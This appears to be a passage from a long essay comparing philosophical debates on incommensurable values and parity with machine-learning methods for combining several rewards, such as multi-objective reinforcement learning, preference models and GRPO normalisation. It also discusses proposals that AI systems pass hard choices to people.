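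Chang accepts the startling consequence that a billion people at subsistence are on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand at the same level. The larger world has more lives worth living and is otherwise the same, so dominance would rank it higher. Chang used the same kind of dominance to argue that the intermediate world is better than P. Chang therefore needs to explain at what level of wellbeing extra people stop making a world better, and the boundary between lower-class and subsistence lives looks no less arbitrary than the edge of a critical band.

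In Rabinowicz's alternative, some permissible ways of weighing quality against quantity favour P however large Q becomes, while others favour Q if it is large enough. Chang objects that views as extreme as the first kind would have to be permissible in other comparisons too, where they would unsettle rankings that seem obvious. But Rabinowicz's model explains why each step looks like an improvement. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that some worlds in the sequence are merely "almost better" than their predecessors, and that this relation, unlike "better", is not transitive. (Carlson uses the same phrase for a different relation.) For example, if there are a hundred steps and a hundred permissible orderings, each ordering could reject a different step and rank every world after that step below A. Each step would then be an improvement according to 99 of the orderings, but all hundred would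 rank A above Z.

The same picture fits the view that these arguments fail because of vagueness, as Thomas (2021) holds for at least some of them in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*. The hundred orderings become a hundred ways of making "better" precise, and it is indeterminate which step fails. But each ordering still includes some slight loss of quality that no number of extra people could make up for, and this is no less strange when it is indeterminate where the loss occurs.

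Nebel's 2015 proposal locates the break in the content of lives instead of the size of populations. On this view, well-being has several dimensions without a common unit, and no number of lives barely worth living contains as much well-being as a population of excellent lives. Nebel uses parity to make the threshold between the higher and lower goods less sharp. Because the parity comes from a conflict between goods within a life, as it does for Lena, it meets the demand that each of two things on a par be better in some way. The proposal still requires some goods that no amount of lesser goods can match, so it faces the same difficulty about the last day of friendship and the million bedtime drinks.

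## How machine learning combines several objectives

Engineers who train machines to pursue several objectives mainly use weighted sums, strict priorities and minimum levels, which philosophers also use to rank lives and populations. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase its expected total reward.

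*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want more power, fewer water shortages for farmers and a lower risk of flooding. Engineers usually give each event a number, such as a large penalty for a flood, and add the numbers. They then train a system, watch what it does and change the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable.

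Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-offs to engineers, when a government should make them. The engineers are also partly guessing, because they never see most of the possible policies, and doubling the reward for power may not double the power produced. A single total also explains little. If a household robot breaks a vase, its total may show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. The owner could then say whether that risk was worth taking.

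### What a weighted sum misses

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate. After each action the system receives a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and each policy has an expected total for each objective. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare policies by dominance across these totals. The undominated policies make up the Pareto front. If engineers can map the front, the people in charge can see the available trade-offs before choosing one.

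Scalarisation turns the vector into a single number, most often with a weighted sum. Suppose a system can follow one of three policies, and the first objective has the weight *w*:

| | First objective | Second objective | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1 | 0 | *w* |
| Policy Q | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* |
| Policy R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No policy here dominates another. But either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so the weighted sum does not select R for any value of *w*.

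If the system may choose at random, it can toss a fair coin to decide between P and Q. Its expected result is then (0.5, 0.5), which dominates R. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general rule: the expected result of a random mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their results. According to *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select are enough to construct every undominated policy. Weighted sums therefore miss undominated policies only when the system must use deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation.

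Even with mixtures, the weights give poor control. Any weight above 0.5 on the first objective selects P, and any weight below 0.5 selects Q. At exactly 0.5, P, Q and all their mixtures tie, so no weight singles out an even balance. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which weights a policy's shortfall from the best possible result on each objective and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. P and Q each fall short by 1 on one objective, and R falls short by 0.6 on both, so with equal weights this method selects R from the three. If the system can mix P and Q, a weight of 0.7 on the first objective selects the mixture that follows P 70 per cent of the time.

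Mixing makes R redundant only for someone who cares about averages, because the mixture's (0.5, 0.5) is an average and one objective gets nothing on any single occasion. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about a commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or on each one. Suppose that only the lower of the two scores matters. If the commuter applies this rule to the averages, the mixture is worth 0.5 and beats R. If the commuter applies it to each journey, the mixture is always worth 0 and R is worth 0.4. *gTLO* (2022) notes that when a scoring rule is not linear, scoring the average outcome generally gives a different result from scoring each outcome and then averaging.

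Priorities can also change after training, so some systems learn a policy that takes as input a set of weights that users can change later. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) does much the same with a small set of policies for different weights.

### Priorities and floors

A designer who does not want speed to make up for danger can give safety strict priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, illustrate this with a system that moves through a small map, where some moves carry a 0.1 probability of disaster. The system takes the safer route even when the other offers a large reward. When two routes are equally safe, it takes the one with more reward. It needs two numbers to do this, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

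Under the "Safety First" axiom, any chance of disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This has the same drawback as letting one good trump another on an objective list. A one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk outweighs any amount of reward, and since two real options are hardly ever equally safe, the second objective would almost never affect the choice. In 2015, Wray and colleagues proposed an algorithm that loosens this priority by allowing each objective some slack.

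With a constraint, the designer instead sets a floor for one objective and maximises another as long as the policy does not fall below it. Suppose a delivery company wants as much profit as possible, provided that its expected safety margin is not negative. Staying at the depot satisfies this constraint, with a margin of 1, but earns no profit.

| | Expected profit | Expected safety margin | Meets the floor |
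|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Fast route | 3 | −1 | no |
| Coin toss between slow route and depot | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Coin toss between fast route and depot | 1.5 | 0 | yes |

The company ranks the slow route above the fast one, but it ranks the coin toss that includes the fast route above the otherwise identical toss that includes the slow one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that constraints can violate a standard axiom of rational choice. The reversal happens because the floor applies to an average, so safe days at the depot offset dangerous days on the road. A company that finds this unacceptable needs a floor for every trip.

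### When a single reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. This claim, the reward hypothesis, would make vectors of rewards unnecessary in principle. In 2021 David Abel and colleagues found goals that no reward based only on the system's latest step can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this result.

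In one of their counterexamples, a robot passes two junctions and should go left at one and right at the other, in either order. There are four possible rewards, one for each direction at each junction. The two acceptable policies, left then right and right then left, collect each of these rewards once between them. So do the two unacceptable policies, always left and always right. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the reward at the second junction can depend on what the robot did at the first.

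*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) considered preferences between sequences of events instead of policies, and found that some of them require a multiplier for later rewards as well as the reward itself. Bowling and colleagues then stated exact conditions for a wide range of settings. They consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A single reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount for later rewards, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

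1. **Completeness:** of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** replacing part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better.
4. **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

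The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The robot's goal violates the fifth, because the robot's first turn reverses which second turn is better. Strict priority violates continuity, and floors can violate both independence and continuity.

Having several objectives does not by itself violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designers can rank every gamble over journeys in line with the axioms, a single reward represents their ranking, however many considerations went into it. The theorem shows only that such a reward exists, so the designers must still work out their trade-offs.

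Incommensurable outcomes violate completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes can be ranked. Bowling and colleagues cite Chang on justice and mercy as an example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward can encode only goals that don't allow incomparability or incommensurability. Replacing the reward with a vector does not automatically allow them. Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom but keep completeness, so their vectors still rank every pair of outcomes. Some pairs go unranked only if the designer compares vectors by a rule that allows this, such as dominance.

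### Rewards fitted to comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often estimate the reward from human judgements. Annotators read two answers and choose the better one. A statistical model then gives every answer a score that fits their choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which A has the score *a*, B has the score *b*, and the chance that an annotator chooses A is:

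*1 / (1 + e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>*)*

The chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If annotators choose A and B equally often, the scores are equal. If an improved version of A beats A 95 per cent of the time, its score is about 2.94 higher than A's. Its score is also about 2.94 higher than B's, so the model predicts that the improved A beats B 95 per cent of the time too.

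The small-improvement argument suggests how this prediction could fail. Annotators who find A and B incommensurable may still have no preference after the improvement, and their choices may stay near 50 per cent. If developers fit the model to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit places B exactly halfway between A and the improved A:

| | Annotators' choices | Best-fitting model |
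|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 34% |
| Improved A over A | 95% | 79% |
| Improved A over B | 50% | 66% |

The model gets all three comparisons wrong. It understates the one clear improvement and predicts a preference for B over A that the annotators do not have. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not help, because no three scores fit these percentages.

The same percentages could also come from annotators who rank everything. If half of them strongly favour A's style and half B's, a small improvement to A changes few votes between A and B, though nearly everyone prefers the improved A to the original. To tell these cases apart, researchers could show the same person the same pair again. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that a person forced to choose between incomparable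 answers will look irrational to the learning system, because the person may choose differently on different occasions.

### Letting annotators decline to rank

Researchers often discard pairs for which an annotator has no clear preference. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep these pairs, on the ground that they reveal where objectives conflict. Their annotators can say that the first option is better, that the second is, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable. With two objectives, let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be A's lead over B in each. Every possible response gets a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score:

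| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>) / 2 |
| B is better | −(*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>) / 2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ × (distance between *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>) / √2 |

The numbers α, β and γ describe how readily the annotator calls things equal or incomparable. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, and A leads by 10 on one objective and trails by 10 on the other. The annotator will almost certainly answer "incomparable". If A improves by 3 on both objectives, it leads by 13 on one and trails by 7 on the other. "Incomparable" then scores 14.1 and "A is better" only 3, so the answer is very unlikely to change. But the annotator prefers the improved A to the original with 88 per cent probability. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this model can therefore reproduce the pattern in Raz's example of the two careers.

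The extra response makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that the search for the best fit can stop at a solution that is better only than its close neighbours. They also prove that some uncertainty about the objectives remains even with unlimited data. The answers determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the answers also determine each one, except for which is which and how large the conflicts between them are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards can fit the same answers equally well, so annotators who only report that two options conflict do not give enough information to identify the objectives.

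Researchers can get more information by asking about each objective separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each person compares two courses of action overall and by each value. The algorithm learns one reward for each value and sorts people into groups with similar priorities. Each group gets its own weights and policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two artificial tasks. The method assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and that each person combines the values in a weighted sum. People can judge two courses of action equal, but not incomparable.

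### Several rewards in language models

Developers who train a language model with several rewards commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. The resulting number determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

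*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards before normalising them, as GRPO does, can erase differences. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. If the first earns both points and the second none, GRPO turns the totals of 2 and 0 into 0.71 and −0.71. If the first earns only one point, GRPO turns 1 and 0 into the same two numbers. The paper's proposed method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the first answer gets 1.41 if it earns both points and 0.71 if it earns one.

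*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO always gives the same signal to two answers in the same group with the same weighted total, but generally does not if developers normalise the rewards separately. If the weights are right, the unequal signals are a defect, because answers with equal totals are equally good and should get the same signal.

Normalising each objective separately removes the effect of arbitrary units, but it also changes the weights by making rare successes count for more. If one of 16 answers is correct and eight are short, correctness counts about twice as much as brevity, and if those counts are swapped, so are the weights. The trade-off therefore varies from question to question without anyone having chosen it.

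Liu and colleagues first compared the methods by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to use software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for the required format. They repeated the training five times. With GRPO, the model averaged 30.2 per cent accuracy and used the correct format 76.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 and 80.7 per cent with GDPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 per cent and the model never produced the correct format.

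In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition:

| Training | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
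| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

In these experiments, the model learned brevity more easily than correctness and improved at it first, at some cost to accuracy. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the model could earn nearly the whole length reward at any of these weights. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked much better than lowering the weight. *SAW* (2026) also finds that rewards level off at different speeds, and proposes weights that change during training.

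*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a reward with large numbers can dominate the standard deviation of the total. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the total's variance. The method replaces the standard deviation with a measure based on how strongly the rewards are correlated. It divides the totals of all answers to a question by the same number, so it keeps the developers' weights and changes only how much each question counts.

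They trained models to write programs using seven rewards, with the largest weight on passing every test and smaller ones on speed and other qualities. The training set had 2,641 problems and the test set 228. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had these results:

| | Passed every test | Ran without errors | Faster than the reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 80.7% | 44.4% |
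| GRPO | 15.8% | 85.5% | 44.7% |
| GDPO | 16.2% | 84.2% | 41.3% |
| CorrGRPO | 24.1% | 80.7% | 51.4% |

The last column counts only programs that passed every test. CorrGRPO does not dominate GRPO, because more of its programs crashed, but most users would accept that in exchange for about 50% more correct programs. The experiment also weakens the case for GDPO. Averaged over four sets of programming problems, GDPO came within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO for the three smaller models and was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Its advantage in the experiments by Liu and colleagues may therefore depend on the task and the rewards.

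Normalisation can also magnify errors. When a reward model gives several answers nearly the same score, dividing by a small standard deviation turns meaningless differences into large ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards were noisy, and little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more radical method that uses only the order of the scores within each group, on the ground that comparisons do not establish the size of the scores. If developers ranked the answers this way on several rewards and added up the ranks, they would be using the Borda count. The ranking of two answers could then depend on which other answers the model wrote.

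In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how trained models handle conflicts between objectives. They wrote 91 prompts and gave them to four models. In each prompt, objectives conflicted, people could reasonably disagree, or important information was missing. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses identified the difficulty and dealt with it suitably; including partial successes raises the figure to 27.2 per cent. They attribute the failures partly to training that compresses several values into one reward. This pilot study did not compare models trained in different ways, so it cannot separate the effect of a single reward from the effect of the training examples.

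## How far the two aggregation problems are alike

A developer who weights correct answers against short ones does the same arithmetic as an evaluator who weights health against knowledge. The two fields use different names, but their methods and difficulties match closely:

| | Ranking lives and policies | Training a system |
|---|---|---|
| No weights needed | one life dominates another | one policy dominates another |
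| Trade-offs | weights on health and knowledge | weights on rewards |
| Strict priority | virtue trumps pleasure | safety comes before any reward |
| Minimum levels | Nussbaum's thresholds | floors for expected safety |
| Arbitrary units | scoring pleasure out of 100 reverses a ranking | a reward with large numbers swamps the others |

The impossibility results carry over too, because they depend on how much information the scores contain, whatever the scores measure. Suppose a developer has three reward models with no common scale and uses only the order in which each ranks the answers. Arrow's theorem then applies just as it does to a minister who knows only how policies rank on liberty, equality and prosperity. Hurley's objection, that the rankings of fully described outcomes could not have been different, has less force for reward models, because the developer needs a method that will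 work for answers no model has written yet.

### Units, purposes and averages

Designers can choose a common unit for their objectives. If a reservoir's control system is given one point per unit of power and loses 1,000 points for a flood, one flood cancels out 1,000 units of power. Nobody can set the value of a friendship this way. But the designers' choice only makes the sum well defined, and does not show that a flood is as bad as losing 1,000 units of power. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which choose a path by a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably in tests. Wang calls this "pragmatic, not normative", because nobody defends the weights as the right way to distribute risk among road users.

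Weights that serve a user's own purpose cannot be wrong in the way that moral weights can. If a commuter tells a route planner that comfort matters twice as much as speed, those are the right weights for that commuter. But many automated systems make trade-offs between people. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies. Sharing organs over longer distances gives sicker patients more access and reduces regional differences, but longer transport can damage the organ. They identified the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The formula policymakers adopt will rank every patient automatically, and a patient who ranks low because of a distance penalty can reasonably ask whether the penalty is right.

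Averages also mean different things in the two settings. A company that randomly sends each of its cars down one of two routes will get close to the average of the two results over thousands of trips. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between law and music has an even chance of each career but will have only one. Liver allocation resembles both cases, because a health service gets close to the average over thousands of transplants, while each patient either gets a liver or doesn't.

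Engineers and philosophers also use "incommensurable" differently. *Ethics2vec* (2025) applies it to criteria that have different units, whereas philosophers who follow Raz apply it to options. Wang illustrates the difference with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other if the pleasure of eating cake is one of the objectives, yet the choice is easy. Two undominated options can also be equally good, such as two baskets of fruit that a shopper would happily swap. A Pareto front therefore shows which options remain before anyone chooses weights, but not which of them are hard to choose between.

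### The argument from parity

Ruth Chang believes that AI design rests on a false assumption about value. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that current design "makes no room for hard choices", meaning choices between options that are on a par. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, develops the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Training a machine-learning system requires a single number for the system to increase or reduce.
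2. Of any two numbers, one is greater or they are equal.
3. Options on a par are neither better, worse nor equally good.
4. Therefore no such number can represent a choice between options on a par.

Goodman uses this argument against the reward hypothesis and against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people value by observing their choices. If Alice takes apple pie instead of lemon sorbet, an observer who assumes she can rank them will infer that she finds the pie at least as good. But she may find them on a par. And if her commitment to an option creates a new reason for it, as Chang thinks, nothing she did beforehand could have revealed that reason.

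Goodman's argument succeeds against systems that rank options by a single score, since no score can represent parity. But the number used to train a system need not be the one that ranks the options. Drago and colleagues fit their model to annotators' answers, including "incomparable", by improving a single measure of how well it predicts them. A system trained with a single number can therefore still learn to recognise unranked pairs. Systems that rank options by a single score are still common, however. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that preference-based methods usually assume that each person has a complete ordering of all possible outcomes.

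Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, expect parity to be especially hard for machines to learn. They think training data would have to record parity separately for each pair because it is not transitive, as with facts about who loves whom. This is too pessimistic. A range of weights leaves Ben unranked against both Ana and a slightly improved Ana but ranks the improved Ana above the original, and calculating this requires only each person's scores and the range.

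Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose an algorithm estimates how likely each applicant is to be suitable. One might want an estimate of 70 per cent to be right 70 per cent of the time for both men and women. One might also want suitable men and suitable women to get the same average estimate, and the same for unsuitable men and women. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an algorithm cannot in general meet all these conditions. Goodman concludes that the rival definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one. But two definitions can conflict even when one is better, so the proof alone does not show that they are on a par. Goodman would also need to show that neither definition is better for the job in question, and that a small improvement to one would not settle the choice.

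### Handing hard choices to people

Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, said that we would have to accept that machines that cannot absorb human values are of limited use. Chang later proposed the Parity Model, in which systems recognise hard choices and pass them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simplified versions, with a grant from the public funder UKRI. In recruitment, the system would alert the hiring committee when two applicants were on a par. The committee would then say which values matter most for the job. This would help settle the case and change how the algorithm works in future. The team is also developing an app for personal decisions, which checks whether a choice is hard, takes the user through the values at stake and asks what the user might commit to.

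A system that recognised a hard choice could also toss a coin. Chang accepts this when the chooser is uncertain, the options are incomparable or the comparison is vague, but not when the options are on a par, because then a person can create a reason by committing to one. Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang argued in a 2025 talk that machines might predict people's commitments but could never make them. The proposal therefore depends on two disputed claims, that parity is a real fourth relation and that commitment creates reasons. If hard choices are only vague or incomparable, then by her reasoning Chang would accept the machine picking at random.

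In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, the interviewer suggests that forced rankings may do little harm, because they go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replies with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be acceptable, but the child ends up with a life their parents designed. The reply is convincing for personal decisions but less convincing for a hiring committee, whose commitment gives a rejected applicant no reason to accept the result. A simpler reason to involve the committee is that it has to answer for the decision, and this reason holds on any view of incommensurability.

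How often a system would have to ask a person depends on the range of acceptable weights. Suppose applicants' scores for two skills are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first skill is acceptable, the acceptable weights give conflicting rankings for roughly one pair of applicants in eight. That many questions would be manageable for a committee but not for a driver. Wang warns that a car that passed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous as well as pointless. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that it is sometimes good for machines to leave nobody responsible for a decision.

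Wang also points out that nobody expected older computer programs to recognise hard choices, so critics need to explain why AI should. One reason Wang gives is that AI systems do more general work with less supervision. Another is that if no exact weights are correct, a system with exact weights misrepresents what even fully informed, unanimous experts would think.

Some writers think incommensurable values reveal a limit on what AI can do, as well as a flaw in its design. McCay argues that conflicts such as justice against efficiency may slow but not entirely stop the automation of legal work. In McCay's view, a system that excelled elsewhere but could not resolve such conflicts rationally would have only "superishintelligence". *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) likewise argues that plural and incompatible values make it hard for AI to model moral questions comprehensively.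 But if neither option is better, there is no better option for a machine or a person to identify. Incommensurability therefore puts machines at a disadvantage only if people can do something more, such as commit to one of the options.

*An incommensurability benchmark*, a 2026 follow-up to McCay's post, accepts that models may improve and asks how to measure this. The small-improvement test suggests one way. A model that declines to rank a legal career against a musical one should still decline after a small rise in the lawyer's pay, but it should prefer the better-paid legal career to the original. Passing would not show whether the model had recognised parity or only vagueness, since both produce this pattern.

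### Postponing the choice of weights

Keeping several rewards separate may only delay the problem of weighing them against each other. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, writes that multi-objective methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". A system with a Pareto front still has to act. In Spizzirri's view, it must either apply weights implicitly, pick arbitrarily and so give up the claim to follow human values, or ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

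The objection is correct about systems that end up using a formula, as in liver allocation. But a system can pick arbitrarily without giving up on human values. Sen's maximisation lets it take any option that is not worse than any other. Benavoli and colleagues describe people's choices with a function that suits this approach, because it returns a set of acceptable options instead of a single best one. If people's values do not favour any option in the set over the others, picking one at random does not ignore anything they value.

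This defence works best if the options really are incommensurable. It also works if the comparison is vague, because then it is not definitely true that the system picked a worse option. If one option is better but nobody knows which, a random pick may be reasonable but can still be a mistake. If the options are on a par, Sen would allow the random pick but Chang would not.

Arbitrary picks also cause more trouble when a system makes many of them. Suppose a hospital's system spends £30,000 to give one patient an extra year of healthy life, then declines to spend £10,000 to give another patient two. Neither decision is dominated, because each trades money against health. But the opposite decisions would have saved £20,000 and gained one more year of healthy life, so if only the totals matter, the system's two choices together are dominated.

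A system that decides often therefore has a reason to keep one set of weights, even if other sets are equally defensible. Someone who chooses a career once has much less need for consistent weights, so the postponement objection is stronger against automated systems than against individual people.

### Looking for a better option

Sometimes a chooser can avoid weighing values by describing the options in more detail. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient about a poor prognosis, and scores the options for honesty and compassion:

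| | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 2 | 6 |
| Tell the patient | 8 | 4 |
| Tell the patient in a hurried phone call | 8 | 1 |
| Tell the patient in person, with time to talk | 8 | 7 |

At first the doctor sees only the first two options, and neither dominates the other. The doctor then notices that there are two ways to tell the patient. If the two ways are equally likely, their average score for compassion is 4, as before. But telling the patient in person is both more honest and more compassionate than saying nothing, so the doctor no longer needs to decide how much honesty is worth.

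London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that refining an option in this way can resolve a conflict between two values. They assume that each option has a numerical score for each value. They also assume a reflection principle, under which an option's present score equals the average score the chooser expects after thinking about it in more detail. The chooser must also give some probability to a range of results in which one refined option dominates all the others.

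Under these conditions, refinement reveals a dominant option "with positive probability". The last assumption already contains most of this conclusion, and the probability could be as low as one in a million. London and Mohseni call the assumption mild because it fails only if the chooser is certain that no such option exists. They prove a stronger result for a chooser with a single scale of value. If thinking costs nothing and the refined versions might differ in value, the expected gain from refining the best option is always positive. When thinking has a cost and its benefits gradually shrink, the chooser should stop once the expected gain falls below the cost.

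This reply to the postponement objection does not depend on a particular view of incommensurability, because a dominant option is best on any positive weights, whether the original gap came from ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability. The reply does assume dominance, which Chang rejects for goods that can upset the balance of a whole. In engineering, refinement helps when developers described the options too coarsely or overlooked some of them, but if they have found the whole Pareto front, no better policy is left to discover among those the system can follow.

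### Uncertainty about the weights

Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights. The system would prefer one option to another only if every model ranked it higher, and would treat the choice as hard if the models' rankings conflicted. This applies Sen's intersection approach to a machine. Wang contrasts it with robust optimisation, an engineering method that also uses a range of weights but assumes that one unknown set is correct.

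The disagreement between models looks the same in both cases, but the right response differs. If one set of weights is correct, a system can assign a probability to each candidate set and rank options by their expected value. For example, if the weight on health is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, its average is 0.6, which puts Ana ahead of Ben by 6 to 5.8. This ranking is a sensible best guess if the only problem is that we don't know the correct weights. It is also acceptable if "better off" is vague, but wrong if Ana and Ben are incommensurable or on a par.

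Even when ignorance is the only problem, averaging needs a common scale for the competing sets of weights. Suppose the weight on health is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.7, with the rest going to knowledge. The average weight on health is 0.575, and Ana leads by 5.875 to 5.85. Now suppose the evaluator expresses the same two possibilities by fixing the weight on health at 1, so that the weight on knowledge is either 1.22 or 0.43. The average weight on knowledge is about 0.83, and Ben leads by 10.8 to 10.5. Rescaling the weights doesn't change how either possibility ranks Ana and Ben, but it changes who leads when the weights are averaged.

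*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows how a system could learn exact weights from people who are often undecided. Its simulated people have several priorities and can be undecided for two reasons. They may be indifferent because little is at stake, as when a runaway trolley will destroy either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or their priorities may conflict, as when it will kill either their mother or a thousand strangers. The model counts a choice as a conflict when the weighted advantages on each side nearly cancel out. With a weight of 0.6 on health, Ana's lead in health is worth 1.8 and Ben's lead in knowledge is worth 1.6. The difference is 6 per cent of their total, so someone whose threshold is 40 per cent would report a conflict. If Ana's knowledge rose by 0.2, the difference would be about 8 per cent, and the person would still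 report a conflict. Someone with exact weights can therefore give the answers that Raz's example leads us to expect.

Forcing these simulated people to choose could distort what the system learned. When undecided people favoured whichever option resembled themselves, the system's rule lost only 2.6 per cent of the value at stake in an average decision, but its worst loss was 39 per cent of the largest possible. Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent when people had to choose, even though these forced choices followed the pattern the system assumed. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference had almost no further effect.

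This last result suggests that a system can learn people's weights without the distinction that matters most to Chang. But Flanigan and Si assume that people have exact weights and report their indecision fairly accurately, and they measure every mistake against those weights. So their simulations cannot show what a system should do if no exact weights exist. Chang would still want the system to distinguish the two kinds of indecision when it acts, because it can toss a coin between the sandwich and the plastic bag but should ask a person about options on a par.
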